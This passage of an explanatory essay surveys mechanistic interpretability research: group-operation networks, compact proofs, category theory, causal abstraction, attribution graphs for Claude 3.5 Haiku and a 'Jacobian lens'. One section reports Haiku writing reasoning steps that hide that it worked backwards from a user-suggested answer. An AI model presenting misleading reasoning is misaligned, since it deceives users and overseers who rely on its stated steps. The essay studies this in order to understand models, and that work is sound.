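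In the S5 network that they studied most closely, Chughtai and colleagues found two matrix representations. The first is a single number, 1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. The second uses four-by-four matrices. The vectors for the 120 rearrangements could have filled 120 dimensions but occupied only 17, the total number of entries in the two kinds of matrix (1 + 16). Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the product of the larger matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. However, that part accounted for only 11% of the variation in the relevant neurons. The explanation also did not show how neurons that only add their inputs and set negative sums to zero could multiply two matrices.

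Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design and found no sign of this matrix multiplication, except in the simple case of the single number. They explained the neurons with cosets. A coset is the set we get by combining one fixed element with every member of a smaller group inside the group. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move whatever is in position 1 to position 5 form a coset.

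In their account, a neuron can test whether two rearrangements together move an object from position 1 to position 5. The first one moves the object to some position in between, and the second must then move it from there to position 5. Each rearrangement contributes a number to the neuron:

```
position in between                                  1    2    3    4    5
number if the first moves 1 to this position        −4   −2    0    2    4
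number if the second moves this position to 5        4    2    0   −2   −4
```

If the first rearrangement moves the object to position 2 and the second moves position 2 to position 5, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If the second moves position 4 to position 5 instead, the sum is −2 − 2 = −4. The sum is zero exactly when the object ends up in position 5. The neuron changes negative sums to zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to distinguish negative sums such as −4 from zero. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and final positions, and their results identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

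Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5. When they removed the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern, 126 lost no accuracy. They also replaced the function that sets negative totals to zero with the absolute value function, and the loss fell almost to zero. The coset account predicts this drop, because a neuron only has to distinguish zero from everything else, and they saw no reason why the matrix account would predict it.

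### Five arrows

Experiments supported both explanations, and *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed how they fit together. The four-by-four matrices act on a four-dimensional space, which has room for five evenly spaced arrows, just as a plane has room for three arrows 120 degrees apart. Each of the 120 matrices only shuffles these five arrows, in the same way that the corresponding rearrangement shuffles the five objects, so following an arrow is equivalent to following an object. The activations of a neuron built from such arrows are made of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found.

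Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties must come from arrows of this kind, and gave examples of functions with only one of the properties. They also described precisely how neurons combine, which neither earlier account had done. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of arrows, so five arrows need 25 neurons. S5 has two matrix representations of the same size, and this neuron count explains why networks learn one of them much more often. The one learned more often can work with five arrows, while the other needs at least ten, and so at least 100 neurons.

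### Measuring an explanation by a proof

Ablations had not settled the dispute. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests of Stander's group on a network that they knew the coset account could not explain, and the results still supported that account. They therefore took a stricter test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

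Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks use attention, which determines how much each number contributes to the output. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so the largest number gets most of the attention and the network copies it. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all.

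The proofs come from programs that calculate an accuracy the network is certain to reach, and the number of operations the program performs serves as the length of the proof. These are the averages for some of the 102 strategies that they tried:

| What the proof relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it runs the network on every input) | 2^47, or 140 trillion | 99.92% |
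| The network's separate parts, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 2^25, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the mechanism | 2^21, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with simpler approximations to some of the matrices | 2^21, or 2 million | 61.0% |

The proof with 34 million operations checks only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and uses the results to draw conclusions about the rest. It is about four million times shorter than checking every input, and it loses less than five percentage points of accuracy.

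The shorter proofs guarantee much less, although the networks are just as accurate as before. This is because the explanation doesn't match the weights exactly. The differences look like random noise, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way, which Gross and colleagues consider a key obstacle to proofs of this kind. A weak guarantee therefore doesn't show that an explanation is wrong.

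Compact proofs come close to measuring what the comment is about. A proof that is much shorter than running the network on every input is a shortcut, and finding one usually requires understanding the mechanism. But a computer carries out the 34 million operations, so a short proof doesn't guarantee that a person can predict the network's answers. The proof also gives only the share of inputs on which the network is right, so it doesn't show what the network does on the others.

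For S5, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and a proof based on the arrows took 0.75 seconds. The arrow proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. They found that many of the networks in that half departed from the arrow pattern, for example by leaving out some of the pairs. A proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any of the 100. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks, although all of them fit both of the earlier descriptions.

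Matrices and cosets can both fit the same network because each describes a real property of its neurons. This doesn't mean that the network has no definite mechanism or that choosing an explanation is a matter of taste. Matrices show that addition on a circle is the same kind of computation, while cosets make it obvious why dropping the minus signs helps. But both descriptions were true of networks that nobody understood, and researchers fluent in both still had to discover how the neurons fitted together.

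### Curves and circles

The circle algorithm conflicts with the simple version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which each feature has its own direction and varies in strength along it. The algorithm represents a number as a position on a circle in a plane, which takes two directions to describe. Linear algebra still applies, because it handles planes as easily as single directions.

Similar shapes appear in networks trained on ordinary data. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 post from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, collects many examples from language models. Days of the week and months of the year lie on loops (the post cites 2024 work by Engels and colleagues). Years in history lie on a smooth curve, and so do character positions in a line of text, which a team at Anthropic described in 2025. Goodfire suggests that the shapes come from the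 data. January is next to both December and February, and neighbouring months appear in similar contexts in text.

When activations lie on a curve, its shape matters to anyone who wants to change what the network does. Suppose the months lie evenly around a circle and the goal is to move the activations from January to July. The straight path runs through the centre, which is equally far from every month and represents none of them. Goodfire demonstrated the problem on a small network trained to predict the next picture of a car in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car formed a curve. Moving the activations along it moved the car smoothly over the hills in the predicted picture, but moving them in a straight line garbled the picture and sometimes made the car jump to a different place.

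Curves can also shorten an explanation. In a language model, Goodfire found a curve of words that rhyme more or less closely with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a long list of single directions, had split this curve into 23 pieces. The automatic labels for these pieces included words beginning with "Hor", words related to absorption, and boundaries between tags in web code. A reader couldn't easily tell from these labels that the pieces have to do with rhyme. Describing the pieces as one curve replaces the 23 labels with a single phrase. However, Goodfire chose this example to make its case, and a few examples don't show how much of a language model consists of such curves.

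Topology, the study of properties that don't change when a shape is stretched or bent, has helped less. Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on circuits, tried for years to understand networks through topology and wrote about it on his blog in 2014. About a decade later, in a comment on an essay based on that post, he said he had found topology useful in places but hadn't got very far with it. He had had much more success with the idea that concepts correspond to directions, and with circuits that connect them.

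This is one researcher's experience, but it has a plausible explanation. Topology ignores distances and angles, and a dot product depends on both. Topology can show that the months form a loop, but not how far apart March and April are or which way the next layer's weights point. Those distances and directions determine what the network does with a month.

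## What does category theory add?

Category theory, the comment's other example, is the mathematics of processes and how they fit together. It is more abstract than linear algebra and began in a branch of topology. A short program can introduce its three basic ideas.

### A program and its last digits

Suppose a program multiplies a whole number by 7, adds 5, and tests whether the result is a multiple of 5. A simplified version does the same with only the last digit:

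```
                    detailed    simplified
start                  238           8
multiply by 7         1666           6
add 5                 1671           1
multiple of 5?          no          no
```

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. In the detailed program, the objects are two kinds of data, whole numbers and yes-or-no answers. The arrows are the three steps and every sequence we can build from them. If one arrow ends at the object where another begins, the two must combine into a single arrow. "Add 5" can follow "multiply by 7", but it can't follow "multiple of 5?", because yes and no are not numbers. The way we group arrows when combining them must not change the result, and each object must have an arrow that does nothing.

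A functor maps one category to another. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it always sends a chain of arrows to the matching chain. In the example, it sends the whole numbers to the ten digits, leaves the answers unchanged, and sends "multiply by 7" to "multiply by 7 and keep the last digit".

The functor pairs up the steps, but it doesn't link the number 238 to the digit 8. For that we need a natural transformation, which connects two functors that start from the same category. Here one functor leaves the detailed program unchanged and the other is the simplification. The natural transformation supplies a function for each object, which we can call keep. For whole numbers, keep takes the last digit, and for answers it changes nothing. Each step f and its simplified version f′ must meet the commuting condition for abstractions, keep(f(x)) = f′(keep(x)), which now covers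 programs with several kinds of data and several kinds of step. If the condition holds for f and for another step g, it also holds for f followed by g:

```
keep(g(f(x))) = g′(keep(f(x))) = g′(f′(keep(x)))
```

A program of ten arithmetic steps, each either "multiply by 7" or "add 5", can be written in 1,024 ways. Checking that a simplification works for each of the two steps shows that it works for all of these programs. Similar rules apply to parts that run side by side, so a team could in principle check the parts of a large system separately and know that the simplification works for the whole system.

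With a functor, the steps don't have to match one to one, although the original condition in Jenner's *Research agenda* requires them to. Suppose an even simpler program tracks only whether the number is odd or even, and its one step, "swap", changes odd to even and even to odd. A functor from this program to the detailed one can send "swap" to the chain "multiply by 7, then add 5", since 7x + 5 is even when x is odd and odd when x is even.

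### Designing networks

People can use category theory to derive a network's design from the properties they want it to have. Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that deep learning has good ways to state such properties and to write networks as code, but no theory that connects the two.

A picture with two pixels, p and q, shows the kind of derivation they have in mind. A layer without constants or cut-offs turns the picture into two weighted sums, using four weights. Suppose we want the layer to treat both positions alike, so that swapping the pixels before the layer has the same effect as swapping its outputs afterwards:

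```
layer             (w1·p + w2·q,  w3·p + w4·q)
swap first        (w1·q + w2·p,  w3·q + w4·p)
swap afterwards   (w3·p + w4·q,  w1·p + w2·q)
```

The last two lines agree for every picture only if w1 = w4 and w2 = w3, so the requirement leaves two weights to train instead of four. For larger pictures, applying the same requirement to shifts gives the standard design, in which a layer uses the same filter at every position in the image.

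An earlier theory based on groups already gave this result. But groups contain only reversible operations, and many algorithms discard information. Gavranović and colleagues use category theory to cover these algorithms as well, and connect the definitions of lists and trees in computer science to networks that process sequences and trees. They also credit Cruttwell and colleagues (2022) with helping to give a categorical account of all of gradient-based training.

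This work explains the design of networks. In the two-pixel example, it shows why the layer has only two different weights, but not what values training will give them or what the trained layer will detect. People already understood the training procedure.

### Diagrams with meanings

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) uses category theory to define what makes a model readable. The paper describes a model's structure with a string diagram, in which boxes stand for processes and wires carry values between them. A functor assigns an actual function or probability rule to each box. To interpret the model, a person attaches meanings to its parts. For example, a wire might stand for brightness, with 0 meaning dark and 1 meaning bright.

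Tull and colleagues call a model compositionally interpretable if it has a rich structure of parts with such meanings. Decision trees and weighted sums qualify, as do causal models whose variables people have named. The diagrams can also support explanations. For instance, if no path of wires leads from an input to an output, the input can't affect the output.

A transformer has a string diagram too, but typically no one knows in advance what its internal parts mean. The framework therefore explains why some designs are readable, but it doesn't uncover what a trained transformer has learned. Tull and colleagues leave open how a system could learn a readable structure from data.

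### Testing a simpler account by intervention

Causal abstraction does deal with what a trained network has learned. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a simple algorithm faithfully describes the causal relations among a network's weights and activations.

Researchers write the algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. They map states of the network to values of these variables, then test the map by intervening, which means fixing part of the network at a chosen value and letting the rest run as usual.

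Suppose a network receives four symbols and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. A simple causal model has one variable for whether the left pair matches and another for the right pair:

```

left    right    answer
A A B C                                 yes     no       no
D E F F                                 no      yes      no
A A B C, with "left" from D E F F       no      no       yes
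```

Suppose the researcher thinks that certain activations hold the "left" variable. She runs the network on D E F F and records those activations. Then she runs it on A A B C and replaces the same activations with the recorded ones. If her map is right, the network should now output yes, although it outputs no for each input on its own. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such tests in which the network gives the predicted output.

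A variable may be spread across many neurons, so researchers often apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations. They replace some of the resulting numbers and then apply the inverse function. In the usual method, the alignment map is a rotation, which is linear, and gradient descent finds the rotation that gives the best test results.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) restate causal abstraction as a natural transformation. The map from network states to variables plays the role of keep, and interventions are added to the steps that must commute. This makes it easy to prove that abstractions stack. If a model with 20 variables is an abstraction of a network, and a model with three variables is an abstraction of the 20-variable model, then the three-variable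 model is also an abstraction of the network.

Real abstractions are leaky, but *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) describes a framework in which the error of stacked abstractions is at most the sum of their individual errors. Stacking two abstractions with errors of 0.03 and 0.05, for example, would give a combined error of no more than 0.08. This limits the error from moving between levels of detail, not the error that may build up as a leaky abstraction runs for many steps.

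Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter kind of abstraction, in which each rule of the simple model must have its own counterpart in the detailed one. In the matching task, the network would have to give the correct answers after interventions and also contain a part that computes "left" from the first two symbols and a part that combines "left" with "right".

### When the map does the work

In the usual method the alignment map is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as we like. They proved that any network then matches any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

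- Someone could number all the possible inputs, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the activations leads to that output.
- The network has room for the steps of the algorithm in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, this is possible because no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. A complicated enough map can therefore identify the input from its activations and compute the value of "left" from it. After an intervention, the map can produce whatever activations make the later layers give the answer that the algorithm requires. The tests then succeed whether or not the network ever computed "left".

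The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and gradient descent might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps on real networks. For a version of the matching task, they used a small three-layer network. With linear maps, the match with the left-and-right algorithm was much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the two variables. With more powerful maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. These maps also scored over 80% on networks whose weights were still random. However, an algorithm that copies the first symbol stayed at chance, about 50%, with every kind of map.

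They found the same problem in language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Only the larger models learned the task, but powerful maps perfectly matched a simple algorithm to models of every size, even before the models were trained. A model with random weights cannot identify who received the gift, so the map must have learned the task itself.

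Testing the map on new material can expose this. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. In the largest model, linear maps were more informative than powerful ones, since their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model improved. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may perform part of the computation too.

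### Counting the map as part of the explanation

A new representation therefore helps people understand a network only if the map into it is itself simple. We have to count the map's complexity, just as we count the dictionary's when we change languages.

The length of the map, together with its success on new inputs, seems a better test than its type, because "simple" can't just mean linear. For the network that adds on a circle, the map has to find an angle, which is a nonlinear operation but takes only a line to state. The reordering that made the multiplying networks readable is also short, but a linear map for a layer with 1,000 activations can contain a million unrelated numbers.

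*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) builds a measure of this kind into a categorical framework. The measure is the number of bits needed to describe a network's parts and wiring, plus the number needed to connect those parts with concepts the reader has. Rewriting the network in simpler parts shortens the explanation only if it removes more bits from the first number than it adds to the second. If a rewrite cuts the first from 1,000 bits to 600 but raises the second from 200 to 700, the total rises from 1,200 to 1,300, and the explanation is worse by this measure.

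Gauderis and colleagues can guarantee that compression improves explanations if the code used to measure length gives shorter descriptions to networks that people find easier to interpret. This condition is most of what we would want to know, and only experiments on people could establish it. They acknowledge that the second cost depends on the reader. Their framework is a plan for practical tools, which they leave to future work.

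### A common language

In these examples, category theory never let people understand a trained network that simpler mathematics had left unexplained. The closest to an exception is the work on networks that combine rearrangements of five items. These rearrangements form a group, which is a category with one object and an arrow for each element, and a matrix representation of the group is a functor from that category to vector spaces. But the researchers found the matrices with group theory and did not need the more general definition. Neither Geiger and colleagues, who set out causal abstraction, nor Sutter and colleagues, who tested it, used categories.

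Advocates of category theory would reply that it is useful as a common language. Gavranović and colleagues describe it as a set of interfaces that people can learn once and use across many sciences. Lorenz and Tull apply category theory to causal abstraction, where researchers had several closely related definitions and no agreement on when to use each. Their framework covers many of these definitions and extends to quantum circuits.

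A general framework can also show where a definition is too narrow. Researchers had conjectured that, under a few minor conditions, every abstraction of a certain strong kind assigns a separate group of low-level variables to each high-level one. Englberger and Dhami describe counterexamples. In one of their examples of concepts that don't line up with neurons, three concepts are stored as directions in a two-dimensional space, like the legal texts, recipes and football reports that shared two activations. They express the overlap by relaxing one of the rules for functors. This contributes to the theory of abstraction, but linear algebra could already explain this kind of overlap.

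*Connected Intelligence*, which describes the Topos Institute's work on new mathematical languages, compares Turing machines to Roman numerals because both work but are clumsy. It proposes a categorical language called polynomial functors as the equivalent of Arabic numerals. This language is meant to describe machines that connect, disconnect and send one another information, whether they are computers, brains or molecules.

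The comparison is useful because Arabic numerals immediately helped people with sums they already wanted to do. A similar success for category theory would be a trained network that nobody could explain until someone described it with functors. Until there is such a case, category theory is a weaker example for the comment than linear algebra. Learning category theory may well save effort for someone who compares many kinds of model, but someone who wants to know what a particular network has learned will probably get further with directions, waves and groups.

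## How much of a large language model can people explain today?

The networks in the last two sections each do one small task, and the researchers who studied them usually had a good idea of which mathematics might fit. A commercial language model answers questions on almost any subject, so nobody knows in advance what to look for. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released in October 2024, arrives at individual answers.

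### A readable substitute

The neurons in the small network in each layer of a transformer are hard to label, probably in part because of superposition. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced these neurons with a substitute that is easier to understand. They trained it to reproduce the small networks' outputs using many more units, only a few of which could be active at once. They call these units features, because each should ideally stand for one property of the text. Their largest substitute for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. They label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

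On its own, the substitute isn't very accurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested a substitute with 10 million features for a smaller, 18-layer model. They used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easy ones. The substitute's top prediction matched the original's half the time.

To trace a particular answer, researchers copy the original model's attention patterns into the substitute and add a correction at each layer for the remaining difference between the two. The corrected substitute always gives the original's exact output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that it works in the same way. But it makes the contributions of features to one another simple to calculate. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 3, and its connection to a feature for saying "Austin" has a weight of 0.4, it contributes 1.2 to that feature.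 An attribution graph maps all these contributions.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues remove the parts that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so a researcher groups similar features by hand until it is small enough to follow.

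### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or might first identify the state and then its capital. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found both kinds of path in the graph. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The features for Dallas also had a direct connection to "Austin".

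They then tested this account on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They replaced Dallas with Oakland in the sentence, traced it again, and found California features where the Texas features had been. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and added the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step path, because an answer that depended only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should not have changed to the capital of California.

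Another of their examples is a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Changing those features at that point changed the final word, but changing them elsewhere had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The substitute may lack the right features for the others, or the model may not always plan.

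They also found a case in which the model's written steps were misleading. They gave Haiku a calculation too hard for it to do unaided and suggested that the final answer might be 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, and the model wrote that the step before had come to 0.8. The graph showed that it had got the 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested 4. When they suggested other answers, the model's written reasoning always arrived at those, which someone who had read only the written steps would not have predicted.

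### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give what they judge to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how much of the model they understand.

Attention is one of the largest gaps, because the graphs copy the model's attention patterns without explaining them. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph shows only that it did so because "Sally" appeared earlier. The graph leaves out a step that research on smaller models has already found, in which attention locates the word that followed "Aunt" the last time. Similarly, when Haiku chooses from three options for the year the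 Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer, B, back to the option marked B but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right.

Some graphs consist largely of corrections, which have no interpretation. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the key words in a request to Haiku for malicious software. The model refused, but the graph at the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of corrections, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

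The features may also be at the wrong level of detail. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active for all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model outputs "during". Larger substitutes tend to have even more specific features, so capturing more of the computation can make the description harder to read.

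A substitute may also reach the same result as the original model by a different route. In the substitute built by Ameisen and colleagues, each feature can contribute to every later layer at once, which makes the graphs much shorter. In an example about capitals, this reduced a chain of seven Copenhagen features to features in the first layer. But in a simpler substitute, features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthened each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph hides it. When the researchers made the same change in their substitute and in the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed considerably more after many layers.

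### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) introduces a more recent method called the Jacobian lens. Researchers use it to look for the part of a model's computation that the model could put into words, rather than trace the whole computation. The method is named after the Jacobian, a table of numbers showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.

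To build the lens, the researchers measured how a slight change in the activations at one layer affects the words that the model outputs at that point or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of the word "seven" by 0.05 in a story about dice, by 0.03 in a recipe and by 0.04 in a news report. The average is 0.04, so the direction seems to make the model generally more likely to output "seven". If the push had raised the score in only one text, because of something peculiar to that text, the average would have been much lower. The lens gives a ranked list of the words that any given activations make the model more likely to output.

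These words can reveal steps that never appear in the output. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7. When the model read search results that someone had made up, the list included "fake" and "injection". (An injection is text planted to make a model follow an outsider's instructions.)

The researchers also replaced a representation the lens had found, swapping "Spanish" for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. When questioned, the model then identified the passage's language as French and the country's currency before the euro as the franc. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. So the representation affects answers that require the model to use that fact about the passage flexibly, while something else controls which language it writes in. When the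 researchers suppressed nearly all such representations, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on complex reasoning.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to a "global workspace". In the neuroscience theory of that name, the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many specialised processes at once. The paper illustrates the theory with the reader's brain, which controls breathing without the reader noticing but also produces mental images that the reader can describe. The paper takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

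Stanislas Dehaene helped develop global workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues note that the representations account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations. Their share of the useful computation may be larger or smaller, since a small signal can have large effects. About 25 of the words are active at once, but many are redundant, and a later analysis found only about six coherent ideas. That is close to the limits on human working memory, although the two counts may not measure the same thing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also wrote a commentary in the document, reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights.

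Some of the model's intermediate steps correspond to ordinary words, which gives the comment some support. But the lens looks only for single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so it could hardly have found anything else. If people have no word for a concept, the lens would miss it or show it as a list of loosely related words. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly meaningless, so this method can't translate what those layers do.

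### The length of the manual

A quarter of prompts and a tenth of the variation are hard to compare, and neither figure measures how long an explanation someone has to read. One proposed measure compares the length of a human-readable manual, in bits, with how much of a model's performance it recovers. By this measure, an explanation improves if it gets shorter without becoming less accurate, or more accurate without becoming longer.

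Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, which depends on the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, reverse its sign and average the results to get the loss in nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5%, and 2.5 nats to 8.2%.

As an example of what success could look like, suppose a model has 100 billion weights and a loss of 2 nats, and predictions based on a 300-kilobyte manual have a loss of 2.5 nats. The manual is about 50,000 words long, so a person could read it in a few days. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 1.6 trillion bits, about 670,000 times as many as the manual's 2.4 million. Nobody has written such a manual for any large model.

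The half nat that the manual loses is a large gap. The Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of its training data. By that formula, lowering the loss from 2.5 nats to 2 takes roughly 500 times as much training computation. A person who mastered the manual would therefore understand about as much as a far weaker model contains, and might be missing the abilities that make the stronger one worth studying.

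Researchers often report the share of loss that an explanation recovers, which can hide this problem. They replace part of the model with the explanation and compare the result with a baseline:

```
share recovered = (baseline loss − loss with explanation) / (baseline loss − original loss)

original loss 2, loss with explanation 3

baseline                                       loss     share recovered
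model with a whole layer's output erased        13           91%
guessing from how common each token is           7           80%
a much smaller language model                    4           50%
```

The explanation is equally good in all three rows. The first score is high only because erasing a layer's output almost destroys the model, so nearly anything would be a large improvement. By the Chinchilla formula, training a model to a loss of 3 nats takes about 1/12,000 of the computation needed to reach a loss of 2, so "91% recovered" can describe a very large drop in ability.

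Comparing explanations by training computation avoids the arbitrary baseline. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI put a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into one layer of GPT-4. The modified model performed like one trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computation. Researchers have to replace parts of many layers to trace a circuit, and the drops in performance may add up.

Average loss can be misleading because most tokens are easy to predict. A few common mechanisms might predict them nearly as well as the whole model does, so a manual that described only those mechanisms could score well while leaving out most of what the model can do. The measure also counts the length of the manual but not the work of applying it, which can be enormous even when the manual is short, as with the chess program. It would be more useful to report an explanation's length, its accuracy, and the time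 a person needs to get a prediction from it.

### Training networks to be readable

Interpreting ordinary models is laborious, so it may be easier to train models that are readable from the start. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights had to be zero. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others normally has a million weights, and each unit depends on 1,000 inputs. If each unit can keep only ten input connections, the layer has 10,000 nonzero weights, and a person who wants to know why a unit is active has only ten inputs to check.

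In a comment on the forum post *Why Not Just Train for Interpretability?*, one of the OpenAI researchers wrote that circuits that had previously required a huge tangle of features from a sparse autoencoder now had simple descriptions. However, these models are much harder to train. Another commenter wrote that useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. The researcher thought this estimate was pessimistic, because the team had concentrated on making the method work at all, but also thought the method was unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary training.

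The other commenter expected a trade-off with any such constraint. A weak one would leave the network almost as messy as before, while a strong one would stop training from finding the solutions that make networks useful. The exception would be a constraint that happens to match how the subject divides up, such as using the same filter at every position in an image network. That kind of constraint could make a network both more readable and more capable.

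A complete explanation of a sparse model would help people understand the ordinary models that most people use only if both kinds learn similar mechanisms. Also, having fewer parts doesn't always make a system easier to understand, as the smallest rule arrays in Wolfram's experiments show.

### Missing concepts or a complicated world?

The post argues that attempts to design readable networks will mostly fail. It claims that the world divides up in certain natural ways, and that a network trained on the world picks up these divisions. A researcher who chooses a readable design in advance is guessing what the divisions are, like someone drawing a map of New York without having looked at the city. If the guess is wrong, the trained network will look like a mess, and the researcher will know that the guess was wrong but not how to correct it. The post's example is the random forest, a method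 from the 2000s that combines many decision trees. Each tree is in a readable format, but people still couldn't see what the parts of a forest represented.

The OpenAI researcher replied that a guess can be useful without being completely right. Sparse autoencoders assume, crudely, that few features are active at once. This could easily have produced meaningless features, but the ones they find seem closer to the real features than neurons are. Requiring few connections as well seems to bring researchers closer still, so they can keep adding constraints and checking whether the results improve.

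A third commenter had spent several months making a model of bacterial DNA more readable, and the results partly support both sides. Many neurons turned out to match recognisable concepts. But the commenter had hoped to find one neuron for each of two well-known 22-letter DNA patterns, and instead found groups of neurons that each responded to one position in a pattern. The model represented both patterns well but had no single direction for either. The commenter would never have guessed this arrangement beforehand.

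A model may not have one right list of features. For example, a model might represent 1,000 animals by their values for 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. A circuit that looks up facts about elephants is easy to describe in terms of animals, but has 50 connections when described in terms of attributes. Another circuit, which determines whether somebody with allergies should leave the room, needs only the furriness attribute, but has a small connection to every furry species when described in terms of animals. A researcher who uses a single vocabulary for the whole model will therefore conclude that one of these circuits is messy, even though each has a simple description.

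The networks that multiply remainders looked messy until somebody supplied the right concept. But people can blame missing concepts for any failure to understand a network, and no number of failures will prove them wrong. This explanation becomes convincing only when someone names the concepts and the description gets shorter.

Others think the subject matter causes most of the difficulty because, as Lillicrap and Kording pointed out, a model has to store many facts about the world. If they are right, any other design that predicted text equally well, even one without matrices, would be just as hard to interpret.

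This is plausible as a claim about size, because a complicated subject requires a long description. But the parts of that description don't have to be tangled together. Suppose a large team of programmers wrote a chatbot by hand, with a chess engine, an algebra package, a procedure for finding rhymes and an enormous list of facts. The program would be far too long for anyone to read. Yet a person could find the entry for where penguins live, change it from Antarctica to Canada, and predict that penguins would start to appear in the chatbot's poems about Canada. Nobody knows whether a program like this could match a modern language model.

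### Full or partial understanding

Researchers disagree about what to aim for next. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for mechanisms inside AI systems is misguided. They doubted that the mechanisms of a very large model can be explained briefly enough for a person to grasp, and recommended studying such models from the top down, as scientists study other complex systems. Even if they are right about whole models, people may still be able to explain particular behaviours, as researchers did with Dallas and Austin. But those examples don't show that such explanations will ever add up to an account of the whole model.

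*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* discusses a different objection, that AI is a kind of engineering and engineers need results more than understanding. A milder version is only that messy experiments are a better use of effort than deep theories while the field is young. The paper replies that people who hold this view should still hope someone else is doing the analysis, in case it turns out to be necessary.

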